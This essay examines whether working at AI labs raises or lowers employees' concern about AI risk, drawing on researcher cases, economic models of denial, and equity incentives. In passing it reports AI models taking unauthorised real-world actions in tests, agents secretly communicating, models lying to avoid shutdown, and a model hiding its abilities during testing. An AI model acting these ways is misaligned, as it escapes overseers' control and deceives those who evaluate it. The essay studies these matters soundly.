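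Leike's change of mind looks more like a response to evidence than a gradual slide into complacency. He names the results that worried him and the later results that reassured him, and he worked at Anthropic during both periods. A constant pull towards complacency wouldn't easily explain why he became more worried and then less worried within about a year. He had also set his standard of success before he joined Anthropic. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), recorded while he worked at OpenAI, his plan was to build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one and have it help solve the rest of alignment. In 2026 he was optimistic partly because that researcher seemed close. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

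But Leike was also judging his own team's work, on a test that his company used to guide its training and that he calls "very imperfect". One reader replied that if many copies of similar models do alignment research and check each other's work, they may all make the same subtle mistakes. Then, in the summer of 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world during tests. That counts against his optimism, because excellent results in staged scenarios hadn't ruled out such behaviour elsewhere.

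His optimism was limited even in January. He wrote that the problem of aligning AI whose actions people can't understand was still unsolved, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which might leave little time to solve it. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He had come to think alignment was more tractable, but there is no sign that he cared less about it or would do less to prevent a disaster.

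Other lab researchers were cautiously positive at the time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, the blog where the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak writes, argued in March that more capable models were also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have made a similar argument. This argument is convenient for people who sell increasingly capable models, so their agreement isn't much additional evidence that it is true.

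### Sam Altman's change of tone

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have matched the leading American models much more cheaply, he called the competition "invigorating" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

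Altman sounded much less worried in 2025 than in 2023. Running OpenAI may have made him care less about the risk, but his audience had also changed. Policymakers in Washington were keen to regulate AI in 2023, and by 2025 they were mostly keen to beat China. Chief executives testify partly to get particular laws, so a change in what Altman asks for is poor evidence that his beliefs changed.

In 2026 his tone changed back. He endorsed the July statement about preparing to pace AI development, and Constantin reports that he later backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. His public statements alone don't show whether he had become more worried or was responding to new political pressure, as he may have been in 2025.

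Altman also isn't a typical newcomer, because he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and could influence its culture far more than it could influence him.

### Worried people who stay or come back

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a research nonprofit and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

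For years, Christiano was among the more optimistic of the prominent researchers worried about AI risk. When he joined the board, he wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it rose to the occasion.

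His case shows that an experienced researcher's sense of urgency can grow a great deal outside the labs. Because he had spent the previous five years elsewhere, it doesn't show how lab work affects anyone. If he had stayed at OpenAI and written the same statement, people would probably have attributed it to what he had seen there. He is also a board member with no OpenAI shares, so the pressures on him will differ from those on an employee whose salary and friendships depend on the company.

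Others, such as Hubinger and Marks, have stayed in ordinary lab jobs while saying alarming things in public. Lichtenberg reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". People like them are easy to overlook when collecting cases of changed minds, because nothing dramatic happens to them, but they may have been just as worried when they were hired.

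### What the 2026 incidents did to everyone's concern

Coxon and Robinson both resigned within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, and both cited it or similar incidents in explaining their alarm. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, adds that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unapproved way to communicate. OpenAI called the episode a potential "warning shot" for loss of control.

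According to Nolan, such incidents spooked many researchers within the labs. But they also frightened people who had never worked at one. After Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Since senators of both parties became more alarmed in the same months as lab employees, working at a lab can't be the only cause of the alarm.

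Working at a lab could therefore be reducing people's concern even while their overall concern rises, for instance if colleagues spend the week after a break-in explaining how they fixed the problem and why it was less serious than it looked. The job could also be adding to their concern, since employees see details that the public doesn't and might have found them even more disturbing. Determining which effect the job has would require a comparison group.

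The earlier cases don't have this problem, because Hinton, Aaronson, Kokotajlo and Sharma had all spoken out before the break-in. But they lived through other events that alarmed many people, especially the release of ChatGPT and the rapid improvement of later models.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

The names above don't show that lab employees usually become more worried, because people whose concern grows have a reason to announce it: they want to warn others. Someone who slowly stops worrying has no such reason. She might transfer from a safety team to a product team, or just stop bringing the subject up at lunch, and journalists wouldn't report either change.

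Counting public cases can mislead. Suppose that at one lab, 50 people have become much more worried about AI risk and 200 have become much less worried. If one in five of the first group says so publicly, but only one in a hundred of the second, the public will hear from ten people who became more worried and two who became less worried. The count would suggest that rising concern was five times as common as falling concern, when falling concern was four times as common.

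People who have left a lab can also speak more freely than those who stay. When current and former lab employees published an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public, all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, says OpenAI fired him after he shared a memo about its security with the board. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* pieces together his account, in which the company told him it wouldn't have fired him without the memo, although its official reason was that he had leaked information. In autumn 2026, Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whatever happened in these cases, colleagues who heard about them might well keep their worries to themselves.

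People who leave aren't completely free to speak either. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Christiano has confirmed that he signed the standard agreement in 2021. Sharma wrote that he wanted to share two internal documents about the pressures he described, but that confidentiality agreements prevented it. Some people whose concern grew at a lab have presumably left without saying so.

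People also think first of the most publicised cases, which may not be typical of what happens to people who work at a lab. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, although Lichtenberg considers the two messages nearly identical. He attributes the difference mainly to timing, because by 2026 the public had turned against data centres and was more willing to believe the worst about AI companies. He also points out that a claim can spread simply because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

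These cases show that people can become more or less concerned about AI risk after joining a lab, so someone thinking of joining one can't confidently expect to become either complacent or alarmed. Many thousands of people work at these companies, and nobody knows how many have quietly changed their minds or in which direction.

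## How can a workplace change what someone thinks about a danger?

In 2026, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the online forum LessWrong that thinking inside labs about safety research is "extremely distorted". He wanted people to count this as a downside when deciding where to do such research.

When readers asked for examples, he said that researchers have an incentive to choose projects that also make models more capable or that can go into a product. They can also easily justify their work as a tiny improvement to something big, so they pass over more ambitious ideas. His other examples were about what people believe. If a safety method already works, nobody has much reason to think hard about how it might fail on far more capable systems. Staff assume that it is good for their own company to go faster and win, a problem he thought was especially bad at Anthropic. They trust what they can see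 much more than abstract arguments, and they overestimate how much knowledge inside the labs matters compared with work outside.

A researcher who moves to a more commercial project may still think AI is just as dangerous. But her estimate of the risk will probably fall if she stops asking how her methods might fail later, since most arguments for catastrophe are about systems that don't exist yet. Judging the risk by the models she works with will also lower her estimate, at least while those models behave well.

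Gao also suggested checking his claim by looking at what lab employees get wrong. He said that typical employees often underpredict both progress in AI capabilities and "scary alignment failures", and that he didn't think this was a coincidence. Over many separate forecasts, a fair-minded person should err in both directions. Consistently erring on the reassuring side suggests bias, though one surprising year can make everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

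Underpredicting capabilities is weak evidence that working at a lab biases people. One reply noted that many other people made the same mistake, and the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clearer path to automated AI research than the academics did. Commercial enthusiasm should also make people expect too much of their models, not too little. Failing to foresee alarming behaviour fits Gao's account better, but he gave no record of forecasts, so nobody can compare lab employees' predictions with those of similar people elsewhere. A lab could easily test this by asking staff and outsiders, before each release, which failures they expect within a year.

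Another commenter agreed with Gao but worried that LessWrong readers would applaud the claim too easily, when lab employees could argue almost as well that those readers' own views are distorted. The commenter still guessed that the distortion was much worse at the labs. They also suggested that staff could sincerely describe a model that regularly misbehaves as their most aligned so far because they may be comparing it with unreleased models that behave much worse.

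Gao accepted that LessWrong also distorts people's thinking, "in kind of the opposite direction", though he considered it much closer to sane. He recommended spending time in both places and correcting for both, but it is hard to know how much to correct. If a lab's culture lowers someone's estimate of the risk by 5 points and the forum's raises it by 30, averaging the two estimates leaves her 12.5 points too high.

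Gao knows the people he describes, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's suspicion. But he is one employee who sees mostly one company, and he doesn't say how his colleagues thought before OpenAI hired them. Understanding how a lab job might change someone's views helps in judging whether it could have changed theirs.

### Believing that a dangerous job is safe

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their choices clash with their beliefs. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied the idea to dangerous work. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an essay from a free-market think tank, summarises their argument that workers take a hazardous job because it pays well, then convince themselves it isn't hazardous, and so don't buy safety equipment when they could.

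Akerlof and Dickens treat a worker's belief about a danger as something she chooses, by weighing the comfort it brings against the harm from the mistakes it leads to. Suppose a chemical worker has a 5% chance each year of an injury that would cost her $40,000. In her first year no protection exists, and if she acknowledges the danger, her dread is as bad as losing $1,500. In the second year she can buy equipment for $1,000 that removes the risk. If she still acknowledges the danger, she buys it, because it prevents an expected loss of $2,000. If she has persuaded herself that the plant is safe, she doesn't, and is on average $1,000 worse off that year. That is less than the $1,500 her comfort was worth, so she is better off overall believing the plant is safe. But if the injury would cost her $80,000, skipping the equipment would leave her $3,000 worse off on average, and she would be better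 off acknowledging the danger.

At an AI lab, the precaution might be to insist on another month of testing, and the person who skips it would bear only a tiny share of the expected harm. Suppose one researcher's vigilance would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. If she values her own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $100 to her, and a little peace of mind could easily be worth more. The same reduction would save 80,000 lives on average among the world's eight billion people. So the pull towards denial could be stronger at a lab than in a chemical plant, at least for someone who thinks mainly of herself. But someone who joined the lab to prevent a catastrophe presumably cares about everyone else too, so she would consider a comforting mistake extremely harmful.

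She can also relieve the discomfort without denying the danger. FEE lists four ways to do this after a decision: reverse it, think more highly of the option you chose, think less of the one you rejected, or decide that the two weren't so different. A worried employee can resign, as Coxon did. Or she can decide that her company does more good than she had thought, that safety work outside the labs is useless, or that somebody else would build the same system if she left. Any of these three beliefs would let her feel better about her job while still putting the chance of extinction at 10%.

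*What just happened?*, an essay on how the AI safety field has changed, describes "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside companies building AGI. The future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find a scenario in which their work helps, and they tend to focus on those scenarios. Jasmine Sun heard one such belief, that superintelligence is coming anyway, from many lab researchers. This suggests that dissonance at a lab may change people's estimates of the risk less than it changes what they are willing to give up because of it.

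There is also evidence against Akerlof and Dickens. The economist Viscusi reports in *Job Safety* that, among 496 workers, those in riskier industries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. In the safest industries, 24% did. If dangerous work generally made people deny its dangers, workers in risky and safe industries should be about equally worried. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, report that workers who saw risks in their jobs also received higher pay for them. These results show that workers know roughly which jobs are more dangerous, but they could all still underestimate the danger of their own.

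How well people judge a danger also depends on their education and the type of hazard. Singleton, in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, found almost no correlation between perceived and actual risk of death at work among people without a high-school diploma. The correlation was strongest among more educated workers who faced hazards that people particularly dread. Lab employees are mostly well educated, and extinction is an extremely dreadful hazard. But they have no past cases of superintelligent AI destroying civilisation to learn from, as chemical workers do with deaths in their industry.

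People who already think a hazardous job is safe are more willing to take it, so proof that its workers underestimate the hazards wouldn't show that the job caused the mistake. To support Akerlof and Dickens's theory, researchers would need to find that workers' estimates of the danger fell after they accepted the job, without new evidence that it was safer.

### When one person's denial encourages another's

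The chemical worker deceives only herself, but Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when denial will spread from one member of a group to the rest. In his model, people work on a shared project and all see the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away preserves hope, which people enjoy for its own sake, but leads them to waste effort on a project they should have dropped. Nobody in the model has private information for others to copy or gains anything by fitting in.

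Denial can still be contagious, because colleagues' mistakes affect everyone's future. If a company learns that its new product will sell poorly, colleagues who ignore this and keep working still bring in some money. That makes the truth less grim and easier to accept, so one person's denial makes the next person's less likely. But if the product could bankrupt the company, every colleague who carries on regardless makes the outlook worse. The truth becomes more painful, and others are more tempted to deny it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

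In the simplest version of the model, each person eventually receives

θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

where θ is the value of the project, e is the person's own effort (0 or 1), ē is the average effort of the others, and α is how much one's own effort counts. After good news the project is worth θH, and after bad news it is worth θL. Denial limits itself if θL is positive and spreads if θL is negative. If people depend on one another enough, the same group with the same facts could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Both are possible when

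(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

where q is the chance of good news. For a project worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, with an 80% chance of good news, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10(1 − α). So the group could go either way once other people's efforts have a weight of more than 40% in each person's payoff. This also requires that people value hope to a middling degree. If they hardly care about it they will all face the facts, and if they care enough they will all deny them.

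According to Bénabou, shared denial is most likely in enterprises that people can't easily leave and that use new, complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of ending in disaster. An AI lab fits much of this description. If AI is as dangerous as many people fear, colleagues who keep training more capable models make everybody's prospects worse, so θL is negative and denial should spread.

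However, this may not be true of everyone at a lab. If alignment turns out to be very hard, a safety researcher who is too optimistic to give up is still doing something useful. On her team θL could be positive, and one member's excessive optimism would make it easier for the others to be realistic. The opposite could be true of the people training the next model. The effect also depends on rivals. If another company would build the same system a month later, colleagues who keep building it add little to the danger, so their denial gives others little extra reason to deny it too.

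It is also unclear whether lab employees have few ways out. Many could find another job quickly, but a new job wouldn't protect them or anyone else from an AI catastrophe. Bénabou says people can also be trapped together by problems that no individual can do much about, such as global warming. By that logic, the general public should be prone to shared denial about AI too. His model therefore explains a difference between lab employees and the public only if employees have something more at stake, such as their reputation, specialised skills or shares in the company.

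News that makes the danger look worse can lead a group either to face the facts or to deny them. It makes carrying on by mistake more harmful, which can cause people to "snap out" of their delusion. But if what happens to each member depends heavily enough on the others, the news can also frighten a group that was facing the facts into denying them. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have made many lab researchers take the danger more seriously, which is evidence against the idea that denial had taken hold throughout the labs.

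Bénabou also predicts that beliefs will spread mainly from the top down. A manager's bad decision can put workers out of a job, while a worker's mistake usually does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to share a manager's delusions than a manager has to share theirs. Workers also tend to share a manager's realism. Amodei talks openly about catastrophe, which might make Anthropic's staff more realistic about the danger. They might also adopt his belief that the company has to stay at the frontier.

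Employees don't always adopt their leaders' beliefs, though. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If OpenAI's staff take their views from Altman, their concern should have dipped in 2025 and recovered in 2026, following his changes of tone, but no known survey tracked it.

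Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm, and relied on case studies of organisations such as Enron and NASA. He had better evidence that individuals resist bad news. In two sets of experiments, researchers told people over several rounds how their IQ compared with that of others. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and more accurately after good news. A significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank no longer reflected low intelligence. Someone who has spent years on a safety technique may take its failure as personally as a low IQ score, but these experiments didn't test that.

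### What secrets do to people who have them

Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought access to secret intelligence could make people stop listening to outsiders. In 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become US national security adviser, that people who get used to this access forget they ever lacked it and think everyone without it is a fool. He said they take two or three years to realise that the secret information leaves out a great deal and is often wrong. Meanwhile, whenever an outsider speaks, they wonder what he would say if he knew what they know. Ellsberg said this is so tiring that they eventually "give it up and just stop listening". He had noticed this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

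The warning doesn't seem to have helped. When Ellsberg later urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of earlier decisions about Vietnam, Kissinger doubted there was anything to learn from them because "we make policy very differently now".

One commenter on Gao's post said Ellsberg's description completely matched their own experience. They regretted that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than the two or three years Ellsberg thought people need to see the limits of what they know.

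Lab employees know about unreleased models, internal test results and plans that they can't discuss. An outsider who relies on last spring's public models may have out-of-date facts, so an employee can have good reason to discount what he says. But she may also start to discount arguments that don't depend on recent facts. For example, an outsider doesn't need secret information to ask how much a model's good behaviour in tests shows if the model can detect that it is being tested.

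Secrecy could keep concern either low or high. An employee who has found internal results reassuring may stop listening to pessimists, while one who has seen an unreleased model deceive its testers may stop listening to people who think AI risk is overblown. In both cases, her view would become harder to correct. Researchers could test whether insiders are right to trust their own information so much by comparing their forecasts with those of well-informed outsiders. If the insiders did much better, their confidence would be at least partly justified.

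### Getting used to a hazard

People can also stop noticing a danger because they live with it every day. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms. The workers mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents, and less with their routine tasks. Another researcher found that construction workers tended to overestimate the risks of jobs they did rarely and underestimate those of jobs they did all the time. In general, the more experience workers have with a hazard without getting hurt, the more confident they are that they can control it.

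*Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which participants repeatedly walked along a plank at the top of a simulated high-rise. With each walk, they felt less anxious and less excited, and they took bigger risks. The people whose feelings faded fastest increased their risks the most, but how anxious they were at the start made no difference. This is a correlation, so fading fear may not be what made them bolder. A simulated fall is also much easier to get used to than a real one, because it can't hurt you.

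At a lab, the routine tasks might be releasing another model, patching a failed test or dismissing a false alarm from a monitoring system. If lab employees are like the oil workers, they will still see extinction as a serious risk because it would be an extraordinary disaster, but they will stop noticing the small failures that could lead to it. An employee could then keep estimating a 10% chance of extinction while paying little attention when a model does something it shouldn't.

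Routine also makes it easy to judge each risk separately and forget that risks add up. In a study that Seabury and colleagues describe, people estimated that a man with HIV had a 5% chance of infecting a woman in one encounter with a condom, but only a 20% chance over 100 encounters. A 5% chance per encounter implies a chance of more than 99% over 100. Likewise, if each of 30 model releases had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 26%. Someone who works on one release at a time might never feel that the risk was above 1%.

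An employee can reasonably become somewhat less concerned after years without an accident. Suppose she thinks her lab's chance of a serious accident is either 10% a year or 1% a year, and finds the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 5.5%. After five years without an accident, the lower figure is more plausible, and her estimate should fall to about 4.5%. If it has fallen to 1%, most of the change is probably drift. Even the fall to 4.5% assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year, but the models are becoming much more capable.

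If familiarity with a danger reduces concern about it, a lab's longest-serving employees should be the calmest. Marks's remark about senior staff is weak evidence against this. Viscusi has also suggested that experience can increase concern, because workers start a job poorly informed about its risks and gradually learn about them.

### What makes people more worried

Seeing things go wrong is the most obvious reason for a lab employee to become more worried. Seabury and colleagues describe a study of 130 manufacturing workers in which accident history helped predict how risky they thought their work was. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, and a safety tester who has read hundreds of transcripts of a model lying to avoid shutdown will easily remember one. Writing OpenAI's safety reports may have affected David Robinson in this way.

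Remembering examples of a model's bad behaviour doesn't necessarily make a tester's estimate of the danger more accurate. Testers look for bad behaviour and create situations that provoke it, so they may come to think it is more common than it is. But if their colleagues fix every failure within a week, they may conclude that failures are always fixable and become less worried. A lab could study these effects by choosing employees at random to help investigate an incident, then comparing their views with those of the employees it didn't choose. Comparing testers with other staff wouldn't work, because worried people are more likely to become testers.

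Colleagues can push a newcomer's concern in either direction. Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that spending long hours among people who receive similar pay from the same company harms a researcher's judgement about safety. Ellen's main example is a lab researcher who offered to read a long outline about controlling AGI and never did, but the researcher may just have been busy.

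A commenter replied that beliefs within an organisation converge over time, so if some employees argue persuasively that AI "will kill us all if we're not really careful", the organisation will end up more worried than it would have been without them. The commenter thought such warnings might be more convincing from engineers outside the safety team, since colleagues expect safety researchers to worry.

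The commenter is probably right that newcomers and their colleagues influence each other, but a lone newcomer will usually change more than the group does. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and joins nine colleagues who put it at 10%, the average is 12%. If everyone then moves halfway towards that average, she drops to 21% and each of the others rises to 11%. The same process would have raised her estimate to 39% if her nine colleagues had put the risk at 50%, whether or not anybody had given her a good argument.

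Some labs may reward people for pointing out risks, as well as encouraging the open discussion that Field and colleagues heard about. A researcher who finds a new way that models can deceive people can publish the finding and become well known. This gives safety researchers a professional reason to find problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

Bénabou's model suggests why a company should promise to protect dissenters before there is any bad news. Once colleagues have committed themselves to a hopeful view, a dissenter makes them miserable, and they may refuse to listen or try to silence her. If they know from the start that they can't silence her, they gain less from fooling themselves. A lab's record of promotions and dismissals would show whether it rewards dissenters in practice. Researchers should look separately at employees who reported a flaw in a model and those who asked the company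 to delay a launch because of one. If only the first group did well, ambitious staff would have a reason to talk about danger but little reason to ask the company to give anything up because of it.

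## Does pay in company shares bias judgement of risk?

Lab employees often own shares in the companies whose products they have to judge, and by late 2026 many of these holdings were worth millions of dollars. Experiments show that even a stake of a few dollars can change how people interpret evidence. But none of these experiments tested beliefs about a disaster that would also kill the people who held them, and one found that ownership makes people overreact to both good and bad news.

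### What lab employees own

Labs pay staff partly in share options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. An award vests when the employee has stayed long enough to keep it. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic for the first six months, so he left with no stock there.

Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83 each in November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on the 19th. At that price, the options and restricted stock units it had granted were worth about $232.5 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) notes that this average is not what any particular employee holds. Anthropic hasn't published how the awards are divided, and none of the restricted stock, which makes up more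 than a third of the total, had vested by the day of the listing. Employees also owe tax and have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, but the total excludes any shares they already own outright.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If that is about right, a typical employee has around $10 million, far below the mean. For comparison, a commenter on Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic put its offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year in late 2025.

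Anthropic employees can't sell all their shares at once. According to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (2026), staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The remaining restrictions end in stages over the following year (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Much of their wealth will therefore depend on Anthropic's share price well into 2027.

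OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to list its shares. It filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Some of the money will go to charity. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which Fore says could come to more than $100 billion. The company also matches employees' donations. One employee who helps colleagues plan their giving said in 2025 that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the sums are large enough that Anthropic reported a cost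 to prospective investors.

An employee who pledges her shares to charity still has a reason to care about their price. If an early employee pledges $5 million of stock, the match turns it into $20 million. If the match is also in shares and the price then halves, her chosen charities lose $10 million. If she believes those charities save lives, she might find that loss harder to accept than losing the money herself.

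### What a delay could cost one employee

Safety work can slow a lab down. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's safeguards against model theft delayed its frontier training by more than a month, and that the company warned investors that safety measures could affect its revenue growth.

A hypothetical engineer at Anthropic earns $500,000 a year and has options on 100,000 shares, plus 50,000 restricted stock units. She finds signs that a new model is hiding some of its abilities during tests. If the company takes her report seriously, it will postpone the release by six months, and the share price will fall by 20%, from $83 to $66.40.

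| Her holding | Worth at $83 | Worth at $66.40 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 options at $2.91 | $8.01 million | $6.35 million | $1.66 million |
| 50,000 restricted stock units | $4.15 million | $3.32 million | $0.83 million |
| Total | $12.16 million | $9.67 million | $2.49 million |

The delay would cost her about five years' salary before tax. One employee rarely decides on a delay alone, but if her report makes it only ten percentage points more likely, her expected loss from reporting honestly is about $250,000, which is still a large sum.

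She might not think of it that way, because the price moves so much anyway. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, so on paper she would have lost $1.3 million in one day for reasons that had nothing to do with her work.

Fear for her own life may not outweigh the money either. If she thinks only of herself and values her life at $10 million, a delay that costs her $2.5 million is worth it only if it cuts her chance of dying by at least 25 percentage points.

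Company shares can lead employees to make worse decisions about risk without biasing their beliefs about it. An employee could estimate the danger accurately and still prefer to release the model because she would profit from the release. Carlsmith also makes this distinction.

Shares can also encourage caution, because a serious accident would lower their price. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe several years away, since an employee may expect to have sold by then. A share price also can't fall below zero, so shareholders' financial losses are limited even if a disaster kills many people.

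The prospect of shares also affects who joins. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that many young workers in Silicon Valley had sought lab jobs because they feared falling into a "permanent underclass" of people with no stake in AI. If shareholders at a lab were less worried about AI risk than outsiders, the cause could be either the shares or differences in who chose to join. Experiments can separate these causes by giving people stakes at random.

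### Experiments on stakes and beliefs

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave nearly a hundred pairs of students documents from a real case in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. Then they tried to negotiate a settlement, and both lost money if they failed.

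When pairs learned their sides before reading the documents, the motorcyclist's guess was about $18,500 higher than the driver's on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their sides only after reading, the difference was about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had a side by the time they guessed, so the larger gap must come mostly from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

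This suggests that someone who studies AI risk before she owns any shares will judge the evidence she reads then more fairly. But studying early doesn't protect her judgement of evidence she reads after she becomes a shareholder, and because the field changes so fast, that may be most of the evidence she uses after three years at a lab.

The students also lost bonuses and settlements because of their bias, so people don't reliably avoid beliefs that are bad for them. But these mistakes cost only a few dollars. An employee could die if she is wrong about AI, though her own opinion hardly changes whether that happens.

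The students had a role to play as well as money to gain, and a student who has to argue for the motorcyclist may start to think like him even if she gains nothing by it. A safety researcher at a lab has a different kind of role, because her job is to find problems. That could make her more concerned about risk while her shares make her less concerned.

In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly chose which of more than a thousand likely voters would receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, worth up to about $100, before Israel's 2015 election. Recipients had an incentive to trade the assets for up to seven weeks. Nobody gave them any political messages, but they were roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

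No single vote could noticeably change the value of these assets, so people weren't simply voting to make money. Jha and Shayo found that the voters had become less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. That could be learning rather than drift, because war does harm the economy and owning shares gives people a reason to notice.

A holding of $10 million is 100,000 times as large as the largest of these stakes, but the effect may not grow in proportion, and nobody has measured it at such sums. The direction of the effect may also differ. Peace was good for the Israeli voters' assets, so owning them made a disaster seem more worth avoiding. At a lab, delaying a model usually lowers the share price first and raises it later, if at all. Owning shares could therefore make employees more aware of what a delay costs.

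In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), Samuel Hartzmark, Samuel Hirshman and Alex Imas found that people overreact to news about goods they own. Participants in their experiments received information about the quality of goods, some of which they owned. After good news, owners became more optimistic than people who had seen the same news about a good they didn't own, and after bad news they became more pessimistic. Non-owners updated their beliefs roughly as much as the evidence justified. Owners overreacted because they paid more attention to news about their own goods and gave the latest news too much weight.

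Ownership also affected prices. People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. In these experiments, that price gap doubled after good news and disappeared after bad news.

If the same is true of lab employees, their concern should swing more than that of outsiders, but it would not always be lower. They would overreact to good news, such as strong test results, and to bad news, such as a break-in. Jan Leike's move from nervousness to optimism within a year would fit this pattern, but it is weak evidence because the test results he relied on also changed a great deal.

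AI differs from the goods in these experiments because the same news can be good for the shares and bad for humanity. A model that can do a senior researcher's job would raise Anthropic's expected profits but also bring closer the recursive self-improvement that many employees fear. Owning shares might make an employee pay closer attention to that model, but it is hard to say whether she would become more excited or more frightened.

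Together, these experiments make it likely that owning shares affects how lab employees think. They give little indication of how large the effect is, and they don't support the view that every shareholder gradually stops worrying.

### Should safety researchers hold shares?

People argued about this under Carlsmith's announcement in November 2025. One critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his job was to help shape and evaluate Claude's character. The critic thought anyone in such a job should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

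Someone else replied that a person whose judgement money can sway may be wrong for the job, since the survival of humanity is at stake. The critic answered that it will rarely be obvious in any particular case that survival is at stake, or that a given precaution would help. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear. The critic has the better argument, because an employee is much more likely to face an ambiguous test result than an obvious choice between the value of her shares and human survival. The students in the lawsuit experiment also had to interpret ambiguous evidence.

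Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the equity for now, if he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to give it up later if his role or the wider situation made that seem right. He said he wanted to be able to donate the money, but also wanted it for his own security, freedom to choose his next job, his family and perhaps children. He added that refusing shares wouldn't free him from financial pressure, because an employee who annoys the company can lose a cash salary too.

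A weakness of his plan is that he would still own the shares when deciding whether they had become a problem, and by then they might be worth far more than when he accepted them.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff refuse equity, they earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and a talented researcher who is only somewhat interested in safety may choose the better-paid work. This is a good objection to expecting individuals to refuse, but it doesn't apply if the company pays its safety staff the same total amount in cash, which Carlsmith also raised as an option. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering. Paying 100 safety researchers $5 million each in cash would cost about half a percent of that per year.

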